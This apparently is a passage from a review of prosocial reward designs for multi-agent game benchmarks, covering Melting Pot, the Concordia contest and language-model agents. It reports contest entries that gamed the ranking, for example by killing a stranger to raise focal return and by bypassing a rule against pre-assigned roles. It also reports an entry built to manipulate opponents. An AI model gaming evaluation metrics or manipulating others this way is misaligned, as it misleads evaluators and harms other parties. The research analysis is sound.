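The payoffs given earlier for Stag hunt and the Prisoner's dilemma illustrate the difference. In Stag hunt, suppose a reward-sharing agent knows that its partner will hunt hare. If the agent hunts stag, the two players earn 0 and 2, an average of 1. If it hunts hare, both earn 2, so its motive favours hare. A reward-sharing agent that keeps hunting stag with such a partner has either failed to recognise the partner or never learned how to respond. More varied training partners could correct either problem.

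In the Prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a defector earns 0 while the defector earns 5, so their average is $(0 + 5)/2 = 2.5$. If it defects, both earn 1 and the average is 1. A reward-sharing agent therefore favors cooperating even with a known defector, although it will earn nothing itself. Meeting more defectors in training would only reinforce this response. The agent also favors cooperating under the 2021 payoffs, where cooperating with a defector gives an average of 2 and defecting gives 1.

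Other prosocial rewards favour a different choice. The table uses the earlier formulas to show how each agent values cooperating and defecting in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The weight $w$ is a 45° agent's penalty for each degree it is off target.

| Agent | With a known cooperator: cooperate / defect | With a known defector: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
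| Reward-sharing | 3 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 1 |
| Inequity-averse | 3 / $5 - 5\beta$ | $-5\alpha$ / 1 |
| 45° target | 3 / $5 - 45w$ | $-45w$ / 1 |

The inequity-averse agent and the 45° agent both defect against a known defector, because cooperating would earn them nothing and leave them far behind the defector. Both also cooperate with a known cooperator if their weights are large enough, which here means $\beta$ above 0.4 for the inequity-averse agent and $w$ above about 0.044 for the 45° agent. The low scores of reward-sharing agents in Melting Pot are therefore not evidence that inequity-averse and 45° agents would be as easy to exploit.

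#### Sharing only part of the reward

A reward-sharing agent does not gain the same flexibility by keeping more of its own reward. Suppose it keeps a share $s$ and receives $1 - s$ of its partner's reward. With a known cooperator, it values cooperating at 3 and defecting at $5s$, so it cooperates only if $s$ is below 0.6. With a known defector, it values cooperating at $5(1-s)$ and defecting at 1, so it defects only if $s$ is above 0.8, and no single share meets both conditions.

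In a single round, no fixed level of sharing $s$ can make the agent both cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors. Between 0.6 and 0.8, it gets both wrong, defecting on cooperators and giving way to defectors. In a repeated game, it might still learn to punish a defector if punishment made that partner cooperate later.

#### How the target is written

The result for social value orientation depends on its exact form. An agent with a target of 90° gets no penalty for giving everything to its partner, so it cooperates with a known defector if $w$ is above about 0.022. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use the same name for a formula that adds up rewards and has no target:

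$$u_i = r_i + \alpha\,(\cos\phi\; x_i + \sin\phi\; \bar x_{-i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the agent's own smoothed reward, $\bar x_{-i}$ is the average smoothed reward of the others, and $\phi$ is the angle. If $\phi$ is 45° and the smoothed rewards equal those of the single round, cooperating with a defector is worth about $3.54\alpha$ and defecting is worth about $1 + 1.41\alpha$. The agent therefore cooperates if $\alpha$ is above 0.47. Two designers could both say their agents have a 45° social value orientation, even though only one of the agents would be able to resist exploitation.

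#### What resisting exploitation can cost

These calculations show which choice each motive favours, but an agent still has to learn to make that choice. Inequity-averse agents trained only with one another might also fail to recognise a defector.

Resisting exploitation can also reduce rewards in a public-good game. An inequity-averse agent grouped with three free riders in *Clean Up* falls behind them whenever it cleans, and its aversion to being behind gives it a reason to stop. If everyone stops, the group earns nothing, whereas the reward-sharing agents that kept cleaning earned up to 28.4 each. The *Cleanup* results of McKee and colleagues also suggest this: agents with a 90° target, which are easier to exploit, did far better than those with a 45° target.

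Whether an agent should tolerate free riders depends on what happens when it stops cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting on a defector raises the agent's reward from 0 to 1. In *Clean Up*, an agent may do better by cleaning the river for free riders than by free riding too and leaving the river dirty.

### Later tests of reward sharing

Later studies have tested new agents on parts of Melting Pot but have not repeated the full comparison of selfish and reward-sharing agents. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) provides the most direct evidence on exploitation, with tests in a bargaining game and in *Commons Harvest: Open*.

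In the bargaining game, two agents bid at the same time for items that one of them values at 5 and the other at 1. Both do well if each bids high only for the items it values more, but each has an incentive to bid high for everything. Selfish agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did this. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well with one another, but selfish agents exploited them and they did not retaliate. This matches the calculation for the prisoner's dilemma. However, these agents had trained only with their own kind, so the experiment cannot show whether they were exploited because of their prosocial objective or their inexperience with other kinds of agents.

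The researchers then tested their own method, Advantage Alignment, which adds the following term to the usual learning update:

$$\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)\,A^2_t\,\nabla\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)$$

$A^1_k$ is the agent's advantage at step $k$, meaning how much better it did than expected, and $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage at step $t$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to the distant past. The last factor is the direction that changes the policy $\pi^1$ to make the action $a_t$ more likely.

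Suppose an agent has done better than expected so far, so the sum is 2. If its current action benefits the other player, with an advantage of 1, the product is positive and the action becomes more likely. If the agent has done worse than expected and the sum is −2, the product is negative and the same action becomes less likely. The agent learns to help players when it has done well and to withhold help when it has not. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

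The *Commons Harvest: Open* test used the 2022 version of the game, in which five focal agents face two greedy strangers. The table gives average scores over the two held-out scenarios, on a scale where random play scores 0.

| Algorithm | Selfish | Reward-sharing |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| OPRE | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| ACB | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Advantage Alignment | 1.63 | – |

Reward sharing lowered the score with two algorithms and raised it with the third. Advantage Alignment did much better than all of them. In recorded episodes, its agents kept more apple patches alive for longer than either kind of PPO agent. But the researchers chose their best agent from ten training runs, so a typical run would probably score lower. The result shows that agents can protect a shared resource from greedy strangers without training on the group's reward, at least in this game.

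A more recent test used *Coop Mining*, in which players gain by mining together. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports that an agent that predicts its partner's intentions outperformed the other methods tested when playing with three of Melting Pot's official bots, which it had not trained with. The test used only two players, so it is weak evidence about how such an agent would perform in a larger group.

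### Language models in the same games

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent on the language model GPT-4 and tested it in 30 Melting Pot scenarios across four games. The agent had no prosocial training reward. It wrote down hypotheses about each stranger's strategy, such as "always defects", and used them to predict what the stranger would do next. Each hypothesis had a value $V$, which changed after every prediction:

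$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent acted on a hypothesis once its value passed 0.7. Starting from 0, four correct predictions in a row raise the value to 0.3, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, which is enough to act on. If the stranger then changes its strategy, a single wrong prediction lowers the value from 0.76 to 0.23, and the agent looks for a better explanation.

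This language-model agent did better than the reinforcement-learning baselines in a cooking game and two versions of rock-paper-scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma, it had the best score in five of ten scenarios, but one of the baselines, OPRE, earned the most overall. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE earned more because it collected resources more efficiently, while the language model often walked across the map for items it could have found nearby.

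Its treatment of strangers was closer to the balance the Melting Pot researchers had called for. With bots that copied its last move, it cooperated fairly consistently and forgave some defections, which avoided long cycles of retaliation. With bots that defected at first but could be persuaded to cooperate, it defected until they changed and then cooperated. But it had important advantages over the earlier baseline agents, which had to learn everything from pixels and rewards. Its prompts explained the rules of the game, and it received the map as text.

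Newer models still struggle with the underlying dilemmas. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in harder versions of *Clean Up* and *Commons Harvest*. The models had to discover hidden rules, such as which two tools to combine to remove a certain kind of waste. They played five trials on the same map, could not communicate, and kept notes from one trial to the next. Because these games were new, the scores are not comparable with those from Melting Pot's own scenarios.

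When each team consisted of five copies of one model, Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. Learning the rules often raised a team's return but did not reliably sustain cooperation. In the cleaning game, fewer and fewer agents did most of the work. In the harvesting game, every team eventually used up all the apples, even though the strongest model had reasoned about the dilemma in its notes.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one group, which is closer to a meeting of strangers. In the cleaning game, one cooperative agent kept the public good going, but its own return suffered. In the harvesting game, a cooperative agent could not save the apples. This is probably because one agent's cleaning benefits everyone, but an apple it leaves on the tree may just be picked by the next player. To protect a shared stock, a generous agent among selfish strangers therefore also needs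 a way to make the others hold back.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that researchers should now use mixed-motive games to train language models as well as to test them. It proposes comparing models that only predict text with models that learn from the lasting consequences of their interactions, for example in a Melting Pot game where players keep their reputations. This comparison could test whether models learn when to help a stranger and when to stop helping.

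## What two contests found

DeepMind's researchers trained the Melting Pot baseline agents using three standard algorithms. Two later contests at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, let outside teams try whatever they thought would work among strangers. The 2023 Melting Pot Contest used four Melting Pot games. The 2024 Concordia Contest applied the same kind of test to text-based worlds, where agents built on a language model talk, bargain and make promises.

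### The Melting Pot Contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, supported the 2023 contest and counted 672 submissions from 117 teams. The organisers, Trivedi and colleagues, chose *Clean Up*, *Allelopathic Harvest*, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma and *Territory: Rooms* as its games. In *Territory: Rooms*, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward from the walls they claim with a painting beam. They can also break through walls and attack their neighbours. Killed players stay out for the rest of the episode.

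Each team submitted a focal population for every game. At first, teams could use 22 public scenarios however they wished. They then had ten days to revise their agents using scores on 12 hidden scenarios. In the final, 23 teams each chose up to three existing submissions. The organisers ran these on 51 hidden scenarios and ranked each team by its best submission. They used 80 episodes per submission, although Tešić and colleagues report only 20 for eight weaker submissions.

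The final was an easier test than it looks from these numbers. The 51 scenarios included the 12 practice ones, so teams had already been able to use their scores on almost a quarter of the final to adjust their agents. The organisers also drew the hidden scenarios from the same types as the public ones and later judged that the two sets were more alike than they had intended.

Eight of the 23 teams beat the best baseline from 2022. The teams' ranking stayed the same when the organisers excluded the best and worst quarters of the episodes, so it was not due to a few lucky runs.

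### What the leading teams built

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote separate rules for each game instead of training its agents, and improved the rules after watching how they did in the scenarios. In *Clean Up*, its agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others only pick apples. A cleaner switches to picking apples if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has recently seen enough other players in the water. It goes back to cleaning when it has seen no apples for three steps.

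These rules bypass Melting Pot's safeguard against assigning jobs in advance, because the agents assign jobs during the first 35 steps. Trivedi and colleagues think hand-written rules did well because the games are easy for a person to understand. They expect trained agents to do better than hand-written rules in more complicated games.

The contest report describes five of the leading entries. The table shows how each handled the choice of berry colour and the prisoner's dilemma.

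| Team | Method | *Allelopathic Harvest* | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows (winner) | Hand-written rules | Prefers red in one version and green in another | Prefers to defect |
| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Plants only red | Cooperates until others defect on it repeatedly |
| Tess-v1 | Training with shaped rewards | Earns a reward for planting red | Earns a reward for cooperating |
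| MeltingTeam | Training with shaped and shared rewards | Earns a reward for planting red | Earns a reward only for mutual cooperation |
| rookie | Training on summed rewards, plus hand-written strategies | Turns itself blue once the field is one colour | Starts each life as a cooperator or a defector |

Four of the five teams settled on a colour in advance. Three chose red, while Marlshmallows submitted one version that preferred red and another that preferred green. An agent built to prefer red works against its hosts when it visits bots that plant green. Marlshmallows' red version also zaps any green player in range. MeltingTeam wanted to reward its agents for planting whichever colour was dominant, but ran out of time.

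#### Shaped rewards

Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training to guide an agent towards useful behaviour. Tess-v1 used it in *Clean Up* to link cleaning with its delayed benefit. Whenever any agent ate an apple during training, the agents that had cleaned in the last ten steps also received a reward. This prosocial outcome reward is more informative than a group-average reward, since an agent that has not cleaned recently gets nothing from someone else's apple.

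In *Allelopathic Harvest*, Tess-v1's agents at first earned a reward of 1 each time they ate a berry, replanted a berry red or removed a player that had planted another colour. They lost 0.1 for removing a player that had planted red. The Classifier Norm Model similarly gives agents a bonus for punishing the players the group would punish, but Tess-v1's designers chose the norm themselves, so its agents had no reason to find out what a new group approved of.

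When the team's agents trained only with one another, they all came to plant red and then forgot that zapping offenders was worthwhile, a problem that norm-learning agents could face. To keep offenders in the game, the team trained eight agents alongside eight players acting at random, and later four alongside twelve.

#### Summed rewards

The team called rookie added up all the agents' rewards and trained on the total. With a fixed number of players, this gives an agent the same goal as the group average, so the entry was close to a reward-sharing agent. To work out what each agent had contributed, the team used a value decomposition network, which splits the expected total into one part per agent:

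$$Q_{\text{total}} = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Here $Q_i$ is agent $i$'s estimate of the value of action $a_i$, given its observations so far, $h_i$. Training adjusts the estimates until their sum matches the reward the group later earns. Suppose three agents estimate 5, 4 and 3, which total 12, but the group regularly earns 15 when the third agent cleans. Over many episodes, the third agent's estimate for cleaning can rise to 6 while the others stay the same. Crediting the agent that cleans in this way addresses the lazy agent problem, and each agent can act on its own estimate during the test.

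The team did not extend this goal to strangers. In the prisoner's dilemma, it wanted its agents to cooperate with one another but only weakly with background players, or even to defect strongly against them. It therefore added hand-written strategies to the learned ones. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, its agents were supposed to turn blue, an unpopular colour, so they could recognise one another. But the team had mixed up red and blue in its software and found the mistake only on the last day. This led to a poor result in that game, so the low score is not evidence about training on summed rewards.

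MeltingTeam used the group average in *Clean Up*, plus a small bonus for cleaning polluted patches. At the start of a training episode, each agent also drew a "persona", either a prosocial one that rewarded it for a higher group average or an antisocial one that rewarded it for a lower average. Of the five, MeltingTeam came closest to a mixture of social value orientations, though its personas had no target angle.

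The same team briefly tested whether varied training partners help. Training with bots from the public scenarios slowed learning and did not help significantly. Sampling a different scenario for each episode made training unstable because the rewards varied widely, and the team abandoned it for lack of time. These results reflect engineering difficulties more than they provide evidence against varied partners.

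### Scoring well at the strangers' expense

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, the organisers wrote that agents would have to cooperate to earn a high return. They chose scenarios where an agent could reach its goals while raising everyone's total reward. But an agent could often do well without raising that total, and the ranking counted only what the focal agents earned.

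High focal returns often came with low background returns, and Trivedi and colleagues found that this problem was most severe among the hand-written entries. In one recorded episode of *Territory: Rooms*, two focal agents killed the one stranger who shared their area, then divided the territory between them.

Suppose each of the three agents would have earned 10 from its walls, and the walls yield the same reward whoever owns them. With the stranger gone, the focal return rises from 10 to 15 for each of the two agents and the background return falls from 10 to 0, but the total is still 30. A ranking based on total reward would therefore not have reflected the killing either, and a reward-sharing agent would have had no reason to avoid it.

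An inequity-averse agent might have had a reason to spare the stranger. After the killing, each focal agent has the same total as its partner and 15 more than the stranger, an average gap of 7.5. If the inequity penalty applies to these totals, killing is worth $15 - 7.5\beta$ to the agent, where $\beta$ is its aversion to being ahead, and sparing the stranger is worth 10. The agent therefore spares the stranger only if $\beta$ is above about 0.67. None of the five entries used such a penalty, so the contest did not test this.

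#### Recognising teammates

An agent has to recognise strangers to treat them differently. The Marlshmallows agents began *Territory: Rooms* with a fixed routine of turning and firing the painting beam, so a neighbour that did not do the same had to be a stranger. Later, when two players first saw each other, each had to fire its beam once. Each player had only eight others to meet, so any player that fired more than eight times was also a stranger.

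Other teams had similar signals. In *Clean Up*, monkey_king's agents formed a line by step 30, counted their teammates and assigned jobs based on the count. The rookie agents at first painted only the middle walls around them.

Agents can recognise teammates without hurting anyone. In another *Clean Up* episode, focal agents lined up to identify one another among background agents that would clean once someone else had started. The focal agents began cleaning so that the background agents would join in, then ate apples for the rest of the episode. The river stayed clean, but the background agents did most of the cleaning. A player that follows a group's custom of cleaning together would have kept cleaning.

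#### Estimating abilities from scores

The organisers also tried to find out what the leading agents were good at. They labelled each scenario by its game and by whether it required an agent to visit strangers, host them, defend itself or respond flexibly. They then fitted a model called a measurement layout to each entry's scores. Leaving out a term for noise, the model predicts

$$\text{score} = \prod_k \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_k - d_k)}}$$

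where $a_k$ is the agent's ability of kind $k$ and $d_k$ is how much of it the scenario demands. Suppose a scenario makes two demands of 1 each, and the agent's abilities are 2 and 0.5. The factors are about 0.73 and 0.38, which gives a predicted score of 0.28. A single weakness therefore lowers the score even if the agent's other abilities are strong.

The winner had high estimated abilities as a visitor, in defence and in flexibility, but of the eight entries studied it had the lowest ability in the prisoner's dilemma. This fits its rule of preferring to defect, which would also have hurt its own agents when they met. A low-ranked team had the highest ability in *Allelopathic Harvest*, although all eight were weak in that game. The ability profiles predicted unseen scores with an average squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.042 when using each team's mean. A less interpretable statistical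 model had an error of 0.012, so the profiles leave out some of what made scenarios hard.

Tešić and colleagues used the same method with labels for prosocial abilities. They also estimated how well each entry did when a scenario required none of these abilities, and found that top entries tended to do better there. They conclude that at least one leading team may have tailored its agents to scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage. This conclusion depends on how well the labels describe what each scenario requires, and the researchers recommend improving the labels.

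#### The organisers' lessons

Trivedi and colleagues found that their assumption that agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players was roughly true of agents trained by reinforcement learning, but not of hand-written ones. They regretted averaging scores over all four games, because the top two teams had done extremely well in a few games and badly in others. Ranking teams separately in each game would have prevented this. They recommended using several measures of social welfare, including what background agents earn, to discourage antisocial strategies.

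A team's rank in the contest therefore measures how well its agents did for themselves in these four games, and is poor evidence of how much a group of strangers would welcome them.

### The Concordia Contest

The second contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* compares its text-based worlds to tabletop role-playing games. An agent describes in ordinary language what it wants to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens and describes the result to the players.

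Every agent used the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Teams could not train or replace it. They wrote only the scaffold, the code that stores memories, makes calculations and sets the model's prompts before the agent acts. Differences between entries therefore came from the scaffolds. The organisers also limited how often an agent could call the model on each turn.

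The organisers built five substrates and labelled each in advance with the abilities they thought it required. They labelled sanctioning "discouraging antisocial behavior".

| Substrate | Situation | Abilities required |
|---|---|---|
| *Reality Show* | Contestants talk, then play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag hunt | Persuasion, sanctioning, convention following, calculation |
| *Pub Coordination* | Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet, and a pub may unexpectedly close | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
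| *Haggling* | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| *Labor Collective Action* | Workers decide each day whether to strike for better pay or keep earning | Persuasion, sanctioning, calculation |
| *State Formation* | Elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance that their own villagers will support | Negotiation, persuasion |

The organisers' final test used 14 new scenarios that varied the time, place and number of players. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. The strangers included unconditional altruists, stubborn characters and players that cooperated only if others did. Each agent also received a life history and personality that its designers had not seen, so a scaffold had to work for many characters.

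#### How the organisers scored it

A scorer based on a language model gave each scenario's outcome a number, which the organisers rescaled so that 0 was the worst possible result and 1 the best. In the Melting Pot Contest, 1 was instead the score of the best earlier baseline, so scores from the two contests are not comparable.

The ranking still did not count how well the strangers did. Instead, the organisers tried to choose situations where an agent could do well only by finding outcomes that benefited both sides, a stricter condition than in the first contest. But they also included some uncooperative strangers, and say that the scenarios contained several opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. One entry, peace_agent, openly set out to manipulate its opponents by repeating and altering their stated plans.

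#### Results

The average agent scored 0.426, less than halfway to the best possible result. Scores varied greatly between scenarios, and in one the average was close to 0.9.

Only five agents did significantly better than a preset agent called "rational", according to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The organisers' summary, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, puts 15 entries above the best baseline. The figures differ because 15 entries are above "rational" in the full ranking, but most of them by too little to rule out chance.

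That ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, the first-round leader, rated 1588, would beat the rational agent (1477) about 65% of the time and the fifth-placed entry (1562) about 54% of the time.

The top five entries then went on to a second round, in which they played among themselves and with the rational agent.

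| Agent | Main idea | First-round Elo | Second-round Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | Look for common ground while keeping its own expected profit in mind | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | Build a model of the situation and the other agents, then reason about it as an adviser would | 1577 | 1538 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | Rate each action's possible loss and choose the smallest | 1562 | 1533 |
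| super_agent | Consider what each agent is thinking and avoid risks | 1566 | 1476 |
| rational_agent | Preset agent for comparison | 1477 | 1459 |
| MegaMind | Choose among several "expert" personalities to suit the opponents | 1588 | 1433 |

The winner, taehun_cgcal, had come fourth in the first round. MegaMind fell from first place to last, below the preset agent, although three other ranking methods put it fourth. An agent's rank therefore depended heavily on which strangers it met, even when the model and the five types of situation stayed the same.

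#### Persuasion, conventions and sanctions

The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these social skills that a scenario called for: persuasion, convention following, negotiation, sanctioning and coordination. The top agents differed from the rational agent mainly in their ability to persuade, and the lowest scorers were notably weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

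These losses are relevant to both motives, because an agent that wants a good outcome for everyone still has to persuade others to join a strike or an alliance, and one that has learned a group's norms still has to judge when a sanction is appropriate.

The organisers labelled whole substrates with the skills they require, so it is hard to tell how much each skill matters by itself. Convention following appears only in *Reality Show*, and coordination only in *Pub Coordination*. A low score in *Reality Show* could reflect trouble with conventions or with anything else specific to that game, such as working out the payoffs of three kinds of dilemma. Sanctioning appears in two substrates, but both also require persuasion and calculation. The organisers' statistical model allows for correlations between labels, but it cannot fully separate skills that so often appear together.

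#### How far to trust the results

Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher on the development scenarios than in the final. The organisers therefore warn that low scores may be partly due to overfitting, meaning that teams adapted their scaffolds too closely to the scenarios they knew. They also note that they tested only one language model, that it sometimes produced meaningless output, and that 14 text-only scenarios cover a small part of social life.

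The model's limitations sometimes prevented a scaffold's strategy from working as intended. Participants described agents that said one thing and then did another, and the organisers found agents that lost track of their goals or became distracted. An agent might therefore have failed to cooperate even with a good plan.

A survey of 20 teams suggests that programming skill also affected the ranking. Teams that rated themselves higher at working with open-source code finished much better, with a correlation of −0.95 between self-rating and final rank (first place is rank 1). The correlation was −0.81 for general coding ability and only −0.10 for machine learning. Participants also complained of software bugs and of a change to the evaluation model during the contest. The differences among many of the entries were so small that a better-tested scaffold could easily finish above one with a better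 idea.

### What the entries imply about the two motives

Neither contest compared the two motives. The descriptions of the five Melting Pot entries and 19 Concordia entries do not mention inequity aversion, social value orientation or learning norms from sanctions. Some Concordia agents came close to learning norms. Synthetic_tom tried to work out the rules of the game and what others were likely to do, and another agent kept track of reputations. But what a group rewards or expects is different from what it approves of, and neither description includes a motive to do what the group approves of. The loss-aversion agent was concerned with its own possible losses, not with inequity.

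Prosocial aims were more common. In the Concordia Contest, one team added an "empathy module" and told its agent to focus on social rewards. Another agent, Soft Negotiator, tried to limit its own worst-case loss while increasing what others gained. The published rankings do not list either agent under those names, so it is unclear how well they did. An agent submitted as FairAltruisticV2 came 21st of 26 in the first round, but there is no description of how it worked.

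The teams could not train the model, so they gave it these aims as instructions. An agent stops receiving a prosocial training reward when the test begins, but a language model still receives an instruction to consider others at every turn. Even if the empathetic agent had done well, that would have been weak evidence for prosocial training rewards.

A Concordia agent could also have learned a group's norms during the test, since it had a memory and could respond to what it observed without retraining. The contest would therefore have been a fairer test of a norm-learning agent than Melting Pot, where an agent's weights don't change during a test. No such agent was entered, so the results don't show whether one would have succeeded.

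The Melting Pot entries provide some evidence on outcome rewards. Teams that trained on shared rewards, or on rewards for helping others eat, were among the leaders. But each team combined these rewards with different networks, bonuses and hand-written strategies, and there were no matching versions without the prosocial part. The earlier baselines included versions with and without it.

The entries show that designers of prosocial rewards have to choose whose outcomes to count. When all the players in training belong to one team, a reward for the whole group is also a reward for the team, and agents get no practice in helping anyone else. Once strangers join, the two rewards differ, and a designer who wants to win on focal return has a reason to count only teammates' outcomes, as the rookie team deliberately did.

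Recognising teammates seems to have been less useful in the second contest. Two Concordia entries, Sherlock and Secret AIgent, tried to detect and cooperate with copies of themselves, and came 23rd and 20th in the first round. Small differences and unreliable output make this weak evidence, but it suggests the tactic depended on the precise control hand-written agents had over their movements.

### Later contests and stronger models

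No rerun of either contest with stronger models seems to have been published. Current models would probably produce less meaningless output and keep better track of their goals, which would remove some of the failures in the Concordia results. It is less clear that they would cooperate more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defected in single-round social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned before choosing. It also cites a study in which models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less. However, Concordia's longer encounters allow agents to build trust and respond to defection, which is impossible in a single round.

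A larger contest at NeurIPS 2025 tested 944 agents from 76 teams in four text-based games. One was a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players exchanged messages before each round and then chose privately. The contest had one division for open models with up to 9 billion parameters and another with no size limit. It rated agents on their games against other entrants and had no separate set of strangers designed to test particular customs.

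*MINDGAMES* (2026), the report on that contest, shows another way rankings can mislead. Agents often broke the rules of a game, and other agents could gain from their mistakes. The effect was greatest in *Secret Mafia*, where six players try to find the hidden killers among them. A few models made so many errors there that an agent could place high by outlasting them. The prisoner's dilemma gave a clearer ranking because it had fewer such errors.

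Its rating system, TrueSkill, has a different drawback for studying cooperation. It updates ratings from the order in which players finish, so three players who cooperate throughout and earn the same amount would draw. If one of them defects at the right moment, it can finish ahead and raise its rating, even though the group earns less. The organisers also looked at agents' total rewards, which do not have this problem.

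They have since released a fixed set of leading agents with low error rates and a schedule of games for testing new agents against them. Researchers could use these to test selfish, prosocial and norm-learning agents against the same opponents, though those opponents would still be agents built to win. IAB Workshop's *GLEE Competition*, part of NeurIPS 2026, adds human opponents in games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion.

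## Do agents follow a convention they did not train on?

A visitor often does better to adopt its hosts' berry colour, but most of the leading Melting Pot Contest teams fixed their agents' colour before the test. Several Melting Pot scenarios test whether agents can adopt their hosts' convention by placing a few focal agents in a larger group whose way of acting stays the same for the whole episode. The benchmark papers report results for selfish and reward-sharing agents but not for inequity-averse or norm-learning ones, so the behaviour of the last two has to be predicted from their training rewards. These predictions assume that each agent has learned to act well on its motive, which real agents often fail to do.

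### Red-lovers among green planters

In the *Allelopathic Harvest* scenario described earlier, four red-lovers visit twelve bots that prefer green and plant it persistently. Whether the visitors should give way depends on how many berries each kind of field yields. If all 348 plants are unripe, the expected number that ripen in one step is the number of plants times each plant's chance of ripening:

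$$\text{all green: } 348 \times (5\times10^{-6}\times 348) \approx 0.61$$

$$\text{even mix: } 348 \times (5\times10^{-6}\times 116) \approx 0.20$$

A red-lover earns 1 from a green berry, so the green field's output is worth 0.61 per step to it. A berry from the even mix is worth more to it, 1.33 on average, but that field's output is worth only 0.27 per step. Actual yields are lower, because a ripe plant produces nothing more until a player eats its berry, but a red-lover clearly earns more reward by giving way.

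Holding out for red is worse unless the visitors can win over most of the field. If a share $x$ of the plants is red and the rest are green, the field's output is worth

$$0.61\,\big[\,2x^2 + (1-x)^2\,\big]$$

to a red-lover. Each share is squared because a more common colour has more plants and each of them ripens faster. With a quarter of the field red, the value falls from 0.61 to 0.42. It keeps falling until a third of the field is red, and gets back to 0.61 only when two thirds is. Four visitors are unlikely to achieve that against twelve determined planters.

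#### Predictions for the three kinds of agent

A reward-sharing agent should plant green. If all sixteen players eat equally, a green berry is worth $(12\times2 + 4\times1)/16 = 1.75$ on average and a red one 1.25. The agent should also leave ripe green berries to its hosts where it can, because each is worth 2 to a host and 1 to the agent. It can see what colour the hosts plant, but it has to infer that they also prefer to eat that colour.

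An agent averse to being behind has a reason to resist the hosts' convention. If everyone eats equally in a green field, each host earns twice as much as each visitor. With the fading factor of 0.975 used earlier, their smoothed rewards are about 3.0 and 1.5, and the visitor is behind the other fifteen players by an average of 1.2. With $\alpha = 5$, it loses about 6 on every step and gains only 0.04 from its berries. An even mix would be wasteful, but it would give everyone the same reward and remove the penalty. This agent would therefore prefer the mix unless it could eat twice as much as its hosts in the green field. An agent averse only to being ahead should follow the convention. To compare rewards during the test, either agent would need to know the hosts' tastes, which are not visible.

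A norm-learning agent should plant green if it can tell that the group expects it. Each host's avatar shows what that host last planted, so an agent that learns from behaviour has plenty of evidence. An agent that learns only from sanctions may have none, because the designers wanted the bots to plant green, not to punish red planters. A Classifier Norm Model (CNM) agent from a red-planting group could do even worse, because its frozen classifier might label green avatars as offenders, which would give it a reason to zap its hosts.

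#### What the tested agents scored

Leibo and colleagues published these average rewards per focal agent for the 2021 version:

| Algorithm | Selfish: in training | Selfish: visiting | Reward-sharing: in training | Reward-sharing: visiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 63.8 | 137.5 | 60.4 | 14.0 |
| OPRE | 61.4 | 140.3 | 92.4 | 39.1 |
| V-MPO | 33.1 | 125.5 | 48.5 | 32.8 |

The exploiter, which had trained with these hosts, earned 161.2. Selfish visitors earned 78% to 87% of that, and reward-sharing visitors earned 9% to 24%. The reward-sharing agents had learned the game, since two of the three populations earned more in training than their selfish counterparts, but they did poorly once they met the green planters.

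The visitors may have kept planting red, or they may have left berries to hosts who valued them more, as their motive would lead them to do. Focal return would be low in both cases because it counts only what the visitors ate.

The selfish agents' high scores are also weak evidence that they followed the convention. Twelve hosts can turn most of the field green without help, so a visitor that never plants can spend the whole episode eating. All three selfish populations earned at least twice as much as they had at home, which free riding on a harder-working group would explain. A record of what each visitor planted would show whether they followed the convention, but the published scores don't include one.

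The agents' training may have made the test unnecessarily hard. The 2021 rules give a reward of 2 for red berries and 1 for any other colour, so the focal agents may never have trained with anyone who preferred green. The 2022 populations trained with both players who preferred red and players who preferred green, but Agapiou and colleagues published the results for individual scenarios as learning curves, without a table of scores.

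Another 2021 scenario reverses the roles, with a single green-planting bot visiting a focal population that prefers red. The residents should zap the visitor before it replants too much of the field. Neither selfish nor reward-sharing residents were consistently better at protecting their convention. Selfish residents earned more with A3C (42.6 against 37.9) and V-MPO (60.7 against 36.2), while reward-sharing residents earned more with OPRE (50.6 against 36.4).

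### Guests in Clean Up

The best way to act in *Clean Up* depends on when the hosts clean. The table gives the predicted behaviour of each kind of visitor.

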